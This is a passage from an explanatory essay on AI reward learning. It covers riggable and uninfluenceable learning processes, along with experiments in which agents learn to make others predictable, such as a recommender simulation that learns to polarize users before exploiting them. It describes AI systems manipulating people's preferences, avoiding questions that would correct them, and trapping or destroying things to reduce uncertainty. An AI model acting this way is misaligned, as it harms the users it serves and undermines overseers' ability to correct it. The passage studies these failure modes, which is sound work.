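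Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian's expected probabilities after seeing the evidence always equal its current ones. The converse is true only in a formal sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average conclusions, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. For the middle row, one such counterpart assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world where both parents say banker, which gives the right averages but isn't what either parent meant.

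*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a practical difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes. It compares the independent parents with a case in which a ghost's wishes settle the answer, whichever parent the child asks. If the child finds the ghost's diary, its expectations about both parents' answers shift equally. If the parents are independent and the child finds the mother's diary, it can choose between her answer, which it already knows, and the father's, which is still uncertain. The process has then become riggable. A learner that knows little may therefore be unable to rig a process that a better-informed learner can.

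### Four cases on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a small gridworld. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for the money, the doctor function gives a reward of 1 for the stethoscope, and every turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps assigning equal probability to the two functions.

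The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and trained two agents by Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, with 1,000 runs for each setup. The standard agent follows the first answer it hears. The comparison agent treats what the mother would say as the right answer, whether or not it asks her. In the results below, the nominal reward is based on the standard agent's conclusion and the true reward on the mother's answer.

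| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its nominal reward | Its true reward | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
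| Either answer, but they agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict that its mother will say banker, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. It therefore spends five turns getting a "yes" it could already predict, while the comparison agent goes straight to the money in one turn.

In the second case, both parents would say doctor, which pays little. The standard agent avoids asking, keeps its even split and scores the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct function, it has earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the step. An assistant with a riggable learning process may therefore prefer to stay uncertain, which is the reverse of the manipulation shortcut. An engineer who watches only for suspiciously quick certainty would miss this.

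Armstrong described this refusal in 2015 with an agent that considers it equally likely that it should bake people a cake or kill them. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. If it expects that asking will commit it to cake, asking is worth 1, while not asking and causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

In the third case, the average conclusion is the same whichever parent the agent asks, so the process is unriggable. The agent goes to the nearer one. Half the time, the father agrees with the mother and the agent earns 5.2 on average. Otherwise it pursues the wrong career and ends with −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

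A careful learning procedure can still be rigged. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong's plain-language account of the paper, illustrates this with the riddle of two guards, one honest and one a liar. An AI system wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. One procedure is to work out which guard is honest and, once certain, ask that guard and accept the answer. This procedure is riggable because a system that is almost sure who is honest, and expects an inconvenient answer, can avoid it by stopping its investigation just short of certainty. It could also take control of the honest guard. Asking a random guard straight away and believing the answer is proper learning by the paper's definition, although half the time the system will be learning from the liar. The definitions cover whether a process learns a fact about the world, but not whether it is the fact that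 people care about.

### One relabelling away from certain loss

A riggable process can lead a system to do something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother now loses the child a point under both functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor function (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty".

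They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. Their theorem about riggable processes is stranger: a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling leaves the evidence and the rule for drawing conclusions alone, and changes only which reward function each conclusion stands for. (It must also turn mixtures of reward functions into the same mixtures of their replacements.)

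The proof builds the bad case directly. In a riggable process there is some point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different average conclusions, R₁ after a and R₂ after b. Relabel them so that they pay as follows:

| | After action a | After action b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Reward under R₂ | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions give one more point after b than after a. But an agent that takes a will be scored by R₁ and receive 1, while an agent that takes b will be scored by R₂ and receive 0, so the optimal agent takes a.

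The theorem shows that nothing in a riggable learning process itself prevents a system from sacrificing reward, though it doesn't show that any particular riggable system will do so. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be due to the payoffs in that test. With different payoffs, the same process could produce an agent that gives up reward to steer its learning towards a conclusion it prefers.

### A fair draw

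Unriggability stops a learner from pushing its average conclusion in a chosen direction, but the learner can still replace one source of conclusions with another that has the same average. The manipulation shortcut therefore remains possible.

Suppose the dinner assistant's learning process defines the reward function by the diner's favourite dish on the day it serves dinner. The assistant can change that favourite only by drawing from a hat one of four slips, each naming a different one of the four dishes. An advertising campaign then converts the diner to the dish drawn. The assistant can't choose the slip, and it must decide whether to draw before it asks the diner anything. Whether or not it draws, each dish has a one-in-four chance of being the favourite at dinner. No policy open to the assistant changes the average conclusion, so the process is unriggable. Yet drawing a slip and reading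 it makes the assistant certain of the favourite, and three times out of four it gives the diner a new one.

The draw is also harder to detect from the information measures than the nudge towards burgers, which lowered H(θₜ), the uncertainty in the current favourite before anyone gathers evidence. The draw leaves H(θₜ) at two bits, and the assistant gains two bits of information about θₜ by looking at the slip, the same figures that two honest questions would produce. The difference shows only in I(θ₀; h), the information about the original favourite, which is two bits after the questions and zero after the draw. If each question reduces the assistant's reward by c and the campaign doesn't reduce it, the assistant earns 1 from the draw and 1 − 2c from honest questions, so it does better with the draw whenever c is positive.

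The restrictions on the assistant keep the process from being riggable. If the assistant could pick the dish itself, look at the slip before deciding whether to run the campaign, or draw a slip after the diner had named an inconvenient favourite, the average conclusion would depend on its policy.

Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example with chess. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because it is then rewarded when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

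Armstrong's 2015 paper gives a stricter condition that would rule out both tricks. It requires the agent's actions to leave the expected conclusion unchanged *given any fact*, including the fact that the slip says ramen. Given that fact, an honest assistant still has a one-in-four chance of concluding that the diner prefers ramen, while the drawing assistant is certain to. Armstrong warns that the condition might be too strong to be useful, and that a bonus for actively seeking out its values would let the agent gain by avoiding anyone likely to contradict what earlier people had told it.

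According to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an agent will manipulate another's action if doing so is worth more to it than observing what the action would have been. When the manipulation can be arbitrary, the target's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function. In the fair draw, the assistant gives up that observation because its score never depended on the original favourite.

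### The message that would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If someone tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that was written in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it was. If the instruction refers to whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own message. If the instruction instead refers to the message that *would have been* there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

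To formalise this, the designer picks a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing. In each possible world μ, the reward function is whatever the original learning process would have concluded under that default:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so its actions can produce evidence about the answer but can't change the answer. In the gridworld, the default was to walk east to the mother, so the comparison agent treated her answer as correct. For the dinner assistant, the default might be to leave the diner alone and ask at the end. A dish drawn from the hat would then have only a one-in-four chance of matching the favourite that counts, so the assistant would no longer find drawing one attractive.

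The formula works with any default, so the designer needs some other basis for choosing one. In the gridworld, defaulting to the father would have been just as uninfluenceable. One default that seems natural is "if nobody had turned you on". For an assistant that has been part of someone's life for ten years, using that default means guessing how those years would have gone without it, including how the person would have changed anyway. The designer must also define the terms the process uses. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process based on asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", and they set that problem aside.

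Making a learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with keeping people in charge. The paper acknowledges that a process which humans can modify while the system is running "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance, but humans are usually kept in the loop because designers make mistakes and need to correct them later. The paper suggests looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

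An appendix describes a purely algebraic alternative that adds a correction to each reward function so that the average conclusion is the same after every action. This method ensures only unriggability, so the fair draw would still be possible.

Even an uninfluenceable learning process can leave the system with a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function, fixed from the start, that measures how much the human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this function, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable, but the agent has a major incentive to inject the teacher with smile-inducing drugs. The commenter concludes that this mathematical approach is most likely a dead end, which seems too harsh, because uninfluenceability governs how a system arrives at its reward function and doesn't guarantee that the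 function is good. A designer who removes the incentive to steer the learning process still has to check what the resulting function rewards.

### When the assumptions about people are false

Assistance games appear to escape rigging altogether, because the robot only updates its beliefs about a θ that it can't change. A reply under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* defends them on these grounds. It argues that problems arise when designers build one component to estimate the reward function and another to act on the estimate, because the second can then steer the estimate. A system that maximises expected reward under a single prior, as in an assistance game, doesn't separate estimation from action in this way.

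Armstrong answers with an older forum post, *Heroin model*, in which an AI system can either force heroin on a person or refrain. The person will desperately seek more heroin if forced to take it, and will moderately avoid it otherwise. The system assumes that people are rational and that their preferences are a fixed historical fact. It considers simple preferences, such as disliking heroin, and compound ones, such as loving heroin if forced to take it and mildly disliking it otherwise.

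At first the system gives a probability of 0.45 to each of two simple preferences against heroin. It is more than 90% sure that heroin is bad, so it doesn't force the drug on the person. Then it learns exactly how people behave in both situations. The only one of its hypotheses that fits is the compound preference, which scores forced heroin at 2 and no heroin at 1, so the system forces the drug on the person. Better predictions have made it behave worse, and further observation won't help, because a sufficiently complicated preference can make any behaviour look rational.

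This qualifies the earlier point that a robot which takes preferences to be fixed will not plan to change them. If θ can include "loves burgers after a month of adverts", the robot may run the adverts to satisfy a preference that it believes the diner has had all along. In its model, this neither changes the diner's preferences nor rigs the learning process.

One commenter objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Because the person never decides whether the system administers heroin, their behaviour can't distinguish the compound preference from one that scores the heroin branch 1,000 points lower. The system's decision therefore depends on its prior, and Armstrong's example uses one that favours heroin. Armstrong agreed that comparing the branches requires some normalisation. The commenter suggested looking at whether people try to bring about or prevent the event, which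 seems sensible when they have the chance. The objection weakens the claim that such a system *will* manipulate people, but doesn't show that it won't.

Another reader proposed replacing the heroin with a sock. The system gives someone a single sock, and the person goes looking for another. This case can have the same formal structure as the heroin case, yet nothing is wrong with it. Telling the two apart requires a view about which changes in a person's behaviour express their preferences and which override them. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that this view can't be derived from behaviour alone. Any pattern of behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a reward function and a way of planning, rational or otherwise, and observing the person in more environments doesn't show which combination is right.

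Armstrong applied the same reasoning to assistance games. Suppose the robot's first move can manipulate the person into pursuing θ′ instead of θ. The robot might treat the person as partly irrational, but then it has to separate their preferences from their irrationality, which it can't do from behaviour alone. Or it might treat the whole pattern as a rational signal of one compound preference. In theory the robot is then only learning, but in practice it chooses whichever of θ and θ′ it expects to be easier to satisfy.

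In a milder example of his, someone values keeping a window shut at 2 and opening it at 1. Suggesting a video about mountain climbing would make them think of fresh air and raise the value of opening the window to 4, while suggesting they look up local pollution would raise the value of keeping it shut to 3. The robot does best by suggesting the video. The person then sincerely endorses opening the window, though they would have endorsed keeping it shut just as sincerely after reading about pollution.

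Armstrong also looked for a way to detect this kind of steering from outside. A system told to satisfy human preferences, and able to change them, would gain by turning people into fanatics for whichever goal it finds easiest to achieve. The easiest goal depends on details such as how the designer scaled the candidate reward functions, so one could rescale them and see whether people end up with different values. If they do, the process is open to manipulation, since a process that can't be manipulated should not depend so sensitively on the system's starting conditions.

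He then found a case that his own test would miss. The system might turn people into yes-men, who agree to anything it proposes. Yes-men are useful under almost every scaling, so rescaling would make no difference and the test would not detect the problem. The dinner assistant would also no longer need its advertising campaign, because it could draw a slip from the hat, suggest that dish and be certain of a yes.

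## Experiments in which a learner or its designer makes others easier to predict

Researchers have built agents that benefit when their surroundings become more predictable, and some of these agents do make them more predictable, by controlling moving dots, monsters in a video game or robots that follow scripted rules. Other researchers have changed how real people answer questions so that a learning algorithm can interpret the answers more easily. No AI system in these experiments changes people's values to reduce its uncertainty about them, but each experiment tests part of that process.

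### An agent that finds things and stops them

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiments closest to the entropy calculations for the dinner assistant. The agents were trained without a task. Each agent keeps a belief about the state of its world, including the parts it can't see, and its objective is to minimise the entropy of its average belief over a whole episode. In the paper's illustration, a goat wanders out of view and the agent becomes unsure where it is, so the agent should find the goat and then build a fence around it.

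The mathematics shows why one objective calls for both steps. Let qₜ be the agent's belief at time t and q̄ the average of these beliefs over the episode. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

H(q̄) = average of H(qₜ) + average of KL(qₜ ‖ q̄)

The first part is the agent's uncertainty at each moment. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second part measures how much the belief moves around over time. Suppose a particle jumps at random among four squares at every step. Ignoring the time the agent needs to find it, the entropies in bits are:

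| What the agent does | Uncertainty at each moment | Movement of the belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Watches the particle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Freezes the particle without learning where it is | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Finds the particle and freezes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that only watches the particle always knows where it is, but its belief changes as the particle moves, so its belief averaged over time is as spread out as if it had never looked. To reduce that spread, the agent must both find the particle and stop it. A dinner assistant with this objective would score worse whenever a diner's favourite changed with the seasons, even if it always knew the current favourite.

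Rhinehart and colleagues tested agents in several simulated worlds. The larger version of one world is a 15×15 grid with an empty room and a busy room containing five moving particles. The agent sees a 5×5 area of the grid and can tag a particle to stop it permanently. In another world, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or pin it against a wall. In a third, taken from the video game Doom, the agent stands in an arena and can turn and shoot approaching monsters. The researchers trained each method for five million steps and then tested it over 150 episodes.

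The best-performing agents found and stopped the moving objects and shot the monsters, although their reward had no term for objects or monsters. Agents rewarded only for gaining information sought out the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In the Doom arena, these agents kept a nearby monster in the centre of their view, where its erratic movement gave them a steady stream of information. Agents with a mixed reward pinned the box against the wall but didn't freeze it. The researchers suspect that these agents kept earning the information part of their reward because the box still moved a little.

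The formula doesn't fully explain these results. Under IC2, the main reward in the experiments, agents gain only by reducing the movement of their belief. IC2 omits the uncertainty at each moment to encourage exploration. In the table, an agent that never looks would get as much of this reward as one that finds and freezes the particle. A reward for reducing both movement and uncertainty produced less control. In the Doom arena, agents with this combined reward shot the monsters in front of them, then turned back and forth over the area they had just cleared, so that they saw as few new monsters as possible. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to control moving things when rewarded for keeping their beliefs steady, but the formula alone doesn't explain why the most successful agents went looking for things to control.

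An agent can reliably eliminate its uncertainty about a monster by killing it. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, an agent of this kind placed among living things "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimates that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more. They also expect several such robots in one place to try to disable one another. The experiments tested neither prediction.

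### The dark room

An agent that gains by avoiding surprise might go somewhere nothing happens. Critics raise this "dark room" objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things act to minimise surprise. If he is right, they argue, animals should find a dark room and stay there, but they don't.

Artificial agents sometimes seek out places where little happens. In the grid with two rooms, Rhinehart and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Berseth and colleagues, in which an agent earns reward for observations that resemble what it has already seen. The agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. Because it chose its actions to earn reward for predictable observations, this result doesn't refute Pope's dark-room argument, which was about systems trained only to predict.

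Rhinehart and colleagues answer the objection by scoring the agent on its beliefs about the whole world instead of on what it sees. Hiding no longer helps, because the particles keep moving and the agent knows that it has lost track of them. Friston and colleagues had argued that the entropy of what an organism senses sets a limit on the entropy of the hidden world, but Rhinehart and colleagues reply that the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one match between states of the world and observations, which fails when anything is out of sight.

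Their reply works only if the agent's model of the world includes the particles, because otherwise the agent has nothing to be uncertain about. They therefore trained a second policy to visit places where the model predicted badly, and used the data it collected to improve the model.

Solving the dark-room problem has a drawback for a system that deals with people, because it removes hiding, a fairly harmless way to avoid surprise. For example, an assistant might hide by no longer suggesting meals to a customer whose choices it can't predict. If the designer penalizes the assistant for uncertainty about every customer, it can reduce the penalty only by learning more about customers who are hard to predict or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

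Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, took another approach and built an agent that switches between avoiding and seeking surprise. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm (a method for choosing among options while still learning which is best) decides which of the two will earn reward. It judges its choices by this score:

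f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

H(agent) is the entropy of the states that the agent visited, and H(random) is the same entropy for an agent that acts at random. Random actions can't respond to anything, so a large difference between the two entropies, in either direction, is a sign of control.

In a maze where nothing moved, an agent that always avoided surprise stood still, while one that always sought surprise explored and reached the goal. In a world of randomly fluttering butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them and the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and consistently found the goal.

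This addresses the dark room problem, but it wouldn't make the agent safer around people, because the score rewards control over entropy in either direction. A dinner assistant could raise its score by getting the diner into fixed habits or by making their tastes erratic, whichever it could do more thoroughly.

### A bonus for a partner who stays the same

*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that repeatedly meets the same partner or opponent. The other agent keeps one strategy during each encounter but may change it afterwards in response to what the robot did. The robot never sees the strategy, so a neural network estimates it from the previous encounter.

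They compare this to beach volleyball. When the ball falls between two teammates, a player could try to predict whether the other will go for it. She could also take a clear step back, so that the other always goes for it and there is less to predict. To encourage the second approach, they gave the robot this reward:

R = (1 − β) × R_task − β × d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁)

Here zⱼ is the robot's estimate of the other agent's strategy in encounter j, and d is the distance between two successive estimates. In most of the tasks, d is 0 if the strategy stayed the same and 1 if it changed. The weight β sets how much stability counts, and the main experiments used β = 0.5.

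The experiments used seven simulated tasks. In four, the robot had to get close to an unseen target on a circle, and in the basic version the target stayed put only if the robot ended the previous encounter outside the circle. In a driving task, the robot had to overtake a slower car while both avoided a hazard in the centre lane. If the robot passed on the left early enough, the other driver adopted the convention that faster cars pass on the left, and moved right the next time. In another task, a robot arm reached for one of three hidden goals. In the last, the robot had to interpret messages from a speaker whose code often changed unless the robot made a detour to visit them.

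With the bonus, the robot earned about as much task reward as an "oracle" agent that could see the other agent's true strategy, and more than the agents trained without the bonus. In the driving task, only the robot with the bonus learned to avoid every collision. In one of the circle tasks, the robot started near two targets that would not stay still. The robot with the bonus went to a more distant target that would stay still, while the others chased the nearby ones.

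The speaker task shows the bonus's effect most clearly. With the bonus, the robot learned to make the detour after about 250 encounters, and then learned what the messages meant. Without it, the robot found the detour at around encounter 1,250, lost task reward by making it, and soon gave it up. The robot with the bonus even beat the oracle, which could see the speaker's current code but still had to work out what it meant each time it changed, which happened often.

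In the circle task with three targets, the robot stabilised the target when β, which sets the size of the bonus, was at least 0.4. It earned the most task reward when β was between 0.4 and 0.8, and neglected the task when β was above 0.8.

This is the manipulation shortcut applied to a strategy instead of a preference. The robot has less to learn because it has changed the other agent. A designer might want this because the robot did get better at the task, and in the driving example the shared convention presumably helped both drivers. But the other agents followed simple scripted rules, and in most tasks all their strategies were equally good for the robot. The robot's reward has no term for what the other agent would prefer, so a stable arrangement that suited the robot but harmed its partner would score just as well as one that suited both. Wang and colleagues name work with people as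 the next step and suggest that stabilising a human's strategy could greatly speed up a robot's learning.

### The same influence without a bonus

A robot can learn to influence others even when it isn't rewarded for stability. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, trained robots to estimate another agent's hidden strategy and predict how their own behaviour would change it. The robots were rewarded only for task performance, added up over many encounters, with later ones counting for less.

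In one simulation, a robot tried to reach an unseen target on a circle. The target moved about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot ended an encounter inside the circle, and the same distance anticlockwise if it ended outside. A version of the robot that considered only the current encounter followed the target accurately. The full version, which also considered later encounters, deliberately stopped short or went too far. This kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point, so the robot avoided longer trips. In the other simulations, all of the other agent's strategies were equally useful to the robot, and looking ahead brought no improvement.

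Two robot arms then played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked a shot, and the blocker earned extra reward for blocks on the left. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. One trained without a model of the striker's strategy stopped 44% of the last 100 shots, and the full version stopped 91%. The full version also drew 41% of the striker's shots to the left, out of a maximum of 50% under the striker's rule. Against the version that considered only the current encounter, the striker spread its shots evenly across left, middle and right. The average reward per shot was 1.15 with influence and 1.0 without it.

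The comparison supports Carroll and colleagues' point that influence depends on the optimisation horizon. Xie and colleagues did not change the task reward, but the robot stopped steering its opponent when it no longer took later encounters into account. The comparison also shows that behaviour can be predictable without being stable. A blocker that knew the rule could easily predict the striker that alternated between left and middle, but Wang and colleagues' bonus would have penalised every switch.

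Neither paper tested whether a robot could steer a person in this way. Xie and colleagues had an expert human player take 40 shots against the blocker that considered only the current encounter. It blocked 29, compared with 18 for the blocker that had no model of its opponent's strategy. They also meant to test the full version, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot imprecisely.

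### Fitting people's answers to an algorithm

The study that changed human behaviour, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), did not use an AI system to influence people. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. To do so, the algorithm needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people choose between behaviours based on what they want.

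They considered two main models, using a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move costs at least a point, coins add a point, hitting a sheep costs 50 points and reaching the destination earns 50. The partial-return model assumes that people prefer the path that has scored more points so far. The regret model assumes that they prefer the path that has thrown away fewer points compared with the best possible driving. In both models, the probability that someone prefers path A to path B is:

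P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

Suppose path A includes a coin that puts it one point ahead of path B, but it leads the wrong way, so its best possible final score is three points lower than B's. The partial-return model gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and the regret model gives about 5%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will draw the wrong conclusion from an honest answer.

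Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model, whereas the usual remedy is a model that describes people better. They tested three interventions. The first showed people each path's score (its partial return) or regret while they compared the paths. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and answer according to it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended model better than those of control groups, which received none of these interventions.

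| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the rule, then test in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the rule, then test in a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

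Showing or teaching the quantity made answers fit closely, while changing the question had a small effect. In a further test, the grid had tunnels that moved the van to random places. There, a question designed to encourage a third preference model, based on expected outcomes, instead shifted people significantly towards the regret model. The researchers suspect that the third row shows no effect because people were tired from learning the regret rule and then a new game. The control group's answers already fitted regret well, which left less room for improvement.

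The significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence. The tests compare individual answers, so ten people supply nearly 500 data points, but one person's answers are unlikely to be independent of each other. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the teaching experiment, they removed nine people from each of two groups but only one from the group taught regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

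A better fit usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to nearly optimal driving. In one exception, people taught the partial-return rule gave answers that matched the partial-return model much better than the control group's, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from them. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the partial-return model, under which different reward functions can explain the same answers. With regret in the new game, the answers fitted no better, but the learned reward functions improved. Making people more predictable to a model therefore does not reliably help it learn what they want.

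### Stating a preference and having one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they do not aim to change what people want. In their account, a person has a hidden reward function, and the interventions change only how the person uses it to produce an answer. In the dinner example, they would want the diner to give clearer answers without any change in θ.

This distinction is fairly secure in the experiment because the researchers had taught everyone what the coins, sheep and destination were worth. A person who answers by the score so far still knows that the destination is worth 50 points. A survey also suggests that people can follow a rule without adopting it. People taught the partial-return rule followed it closely but gave it an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for those taught the regret rule.

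Outside a game, people aren't given a table of points, and decades of psychology research suggest that they often work out a preference while answering, so the question helps create it. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later described such results as the construction of preference. If choosing and pricing give opposite answers, an algorithm can't treat either as a direct measurement of a θ that existed beforehand.

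Giving an answer can also affect what people prefer later. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had "chosen" it. In a later experiment, people misled in this way became more likely to pick the rejected face when they chose again, partly because they believed they had already said they preferred it.

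These findings don't show that the teaching or the reworded questions changed what anyone wanted, but they do mean that each case needs checking for whether people have the preferences they state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected people's answers straight after the training, so their data can't show whether a taught rule wears off or becomes the way someone judges. They also acknowledge research suggesting that answers in this kind of training are closer to survey responses than to observations of stable preferences.

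The distinction probably holds best for preferences that people have tested by experience. A diner who has eaten burgers and ramen for years can answer questions in any format without changing what they want. But a diner choosing between two unfamiliar dishes may have no favourite until the assistant asks, and the wording of the question can influence which one they come to prefer.

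## Do recommender systems make their users more predictable?

Russell's claim about click-maximising algorithms combines four propositions: recommendations can change users, the change makes users more predictable, the algorithm's objective rewards this change, and algorithms on real platforms have learned to cause it. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for all four. A simulation can show that an algorithm would learn to change people who respond in a certain way, but only studies of people can show whether they respond that way.

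When a study finds that users' behaviour has changed, the cause may also be new information rather than a change in preferences. A viewer who discovers a cookery channel and then watches ten of its videos may have wanted such a channel for years without knowing that it existed.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a small simulation to test whether an algorithm would learn the behavior Russell describes. Each simulated user consists of three probabilities, those of clicking on an article from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing articles, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist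 clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest.

The algorithm makes 30 recommendations to one user and earns a point for every click. Its only data are how many articles from each source it has recommended and how many of those the user clicked on, so it has no direct access to the user's three numbers. It uses Q-learning, and clicks late in the session count almost as much as early ones.

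Users can be influenced in only one way. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way.

The algorithm learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending left-wing and centrist articles to infer the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which the user had come to prefer more strongly. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

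Showing a user opposing articles first can get more clicks overall. Suppose that each right-wing article raises a strong left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles by exactly 10% of its current value. Seven right-wing articles then raise it from 40% to the 75% ceiling. Showing 30 left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average, whereas showing seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95.

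Kasirzadeh and Evans say that an algorithm exploits user tampering if it would have learned to act differently had its recommendations not affected what users like. The simulation's centrist user provides a rough check of this, because no article polarises that user. The algorithm gave that user centrist articles.

The researchers also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best click rate so far. It earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying, because the learning algorithm repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that tampering gained little even in a world designed to permit it. (The comparison isn't quite clean, since the random phase also shows users some opposing articles and so polarises them a little.)

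### What the simulation assumes

The simulated algorithm optimized for clicks, and more clicks don't always mean more predictability. When the strong left user's probability of clicking on a left-wing article rises from 40% to 75%, the uncertainty about whether they will click falls from 0.97 to 0.81 bits. But when a moderate left user's probability rises from 30% to 50%, the uncertainty rises from 0.88 bits to 1 bit, so that user becomes harder to predict despite clicking more.

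The polarising effect is an assumption of the simulation, so the simulation can't be evidence that people react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the assumption on an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), who paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side of politics. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that change was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't fully support applying the same rule to both sides, as the simulation does. Bail and colleagues also measured political attitudes, whereas the simulation's assumption is about clicks.

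In contrast, a Facebook experiment by Ro'ee Levy found that encouraging people to follow news outlets from the opposing side reduced their hostility towards it (cited in Sparr, 2022, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*). Sparr notes that hostility and disagreement on issues are separate, so both findings could be right. A recommender designer would still not know which rule to put into a simulation.

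Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is highly abstract and suggest adding longer sessions, more sources, and users whose tastes also change for outside reasons. Their result assumes that showing people opposing articles makes them click more on articles from their own side. If so, an algorithm rewarded for total clicks can learn to exploit this effect, even if it wasn't programmed with the information that users can change.

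### Manipulating users on purpose

Sparr's master's thesis asks what happens when the operator wants users to hold particular beliefs. Each simulated user has a belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and each article has a bias on the same scale. If d is the article's bias minus the user's belief, the belief moves in proportion to:

d(1 − d²)

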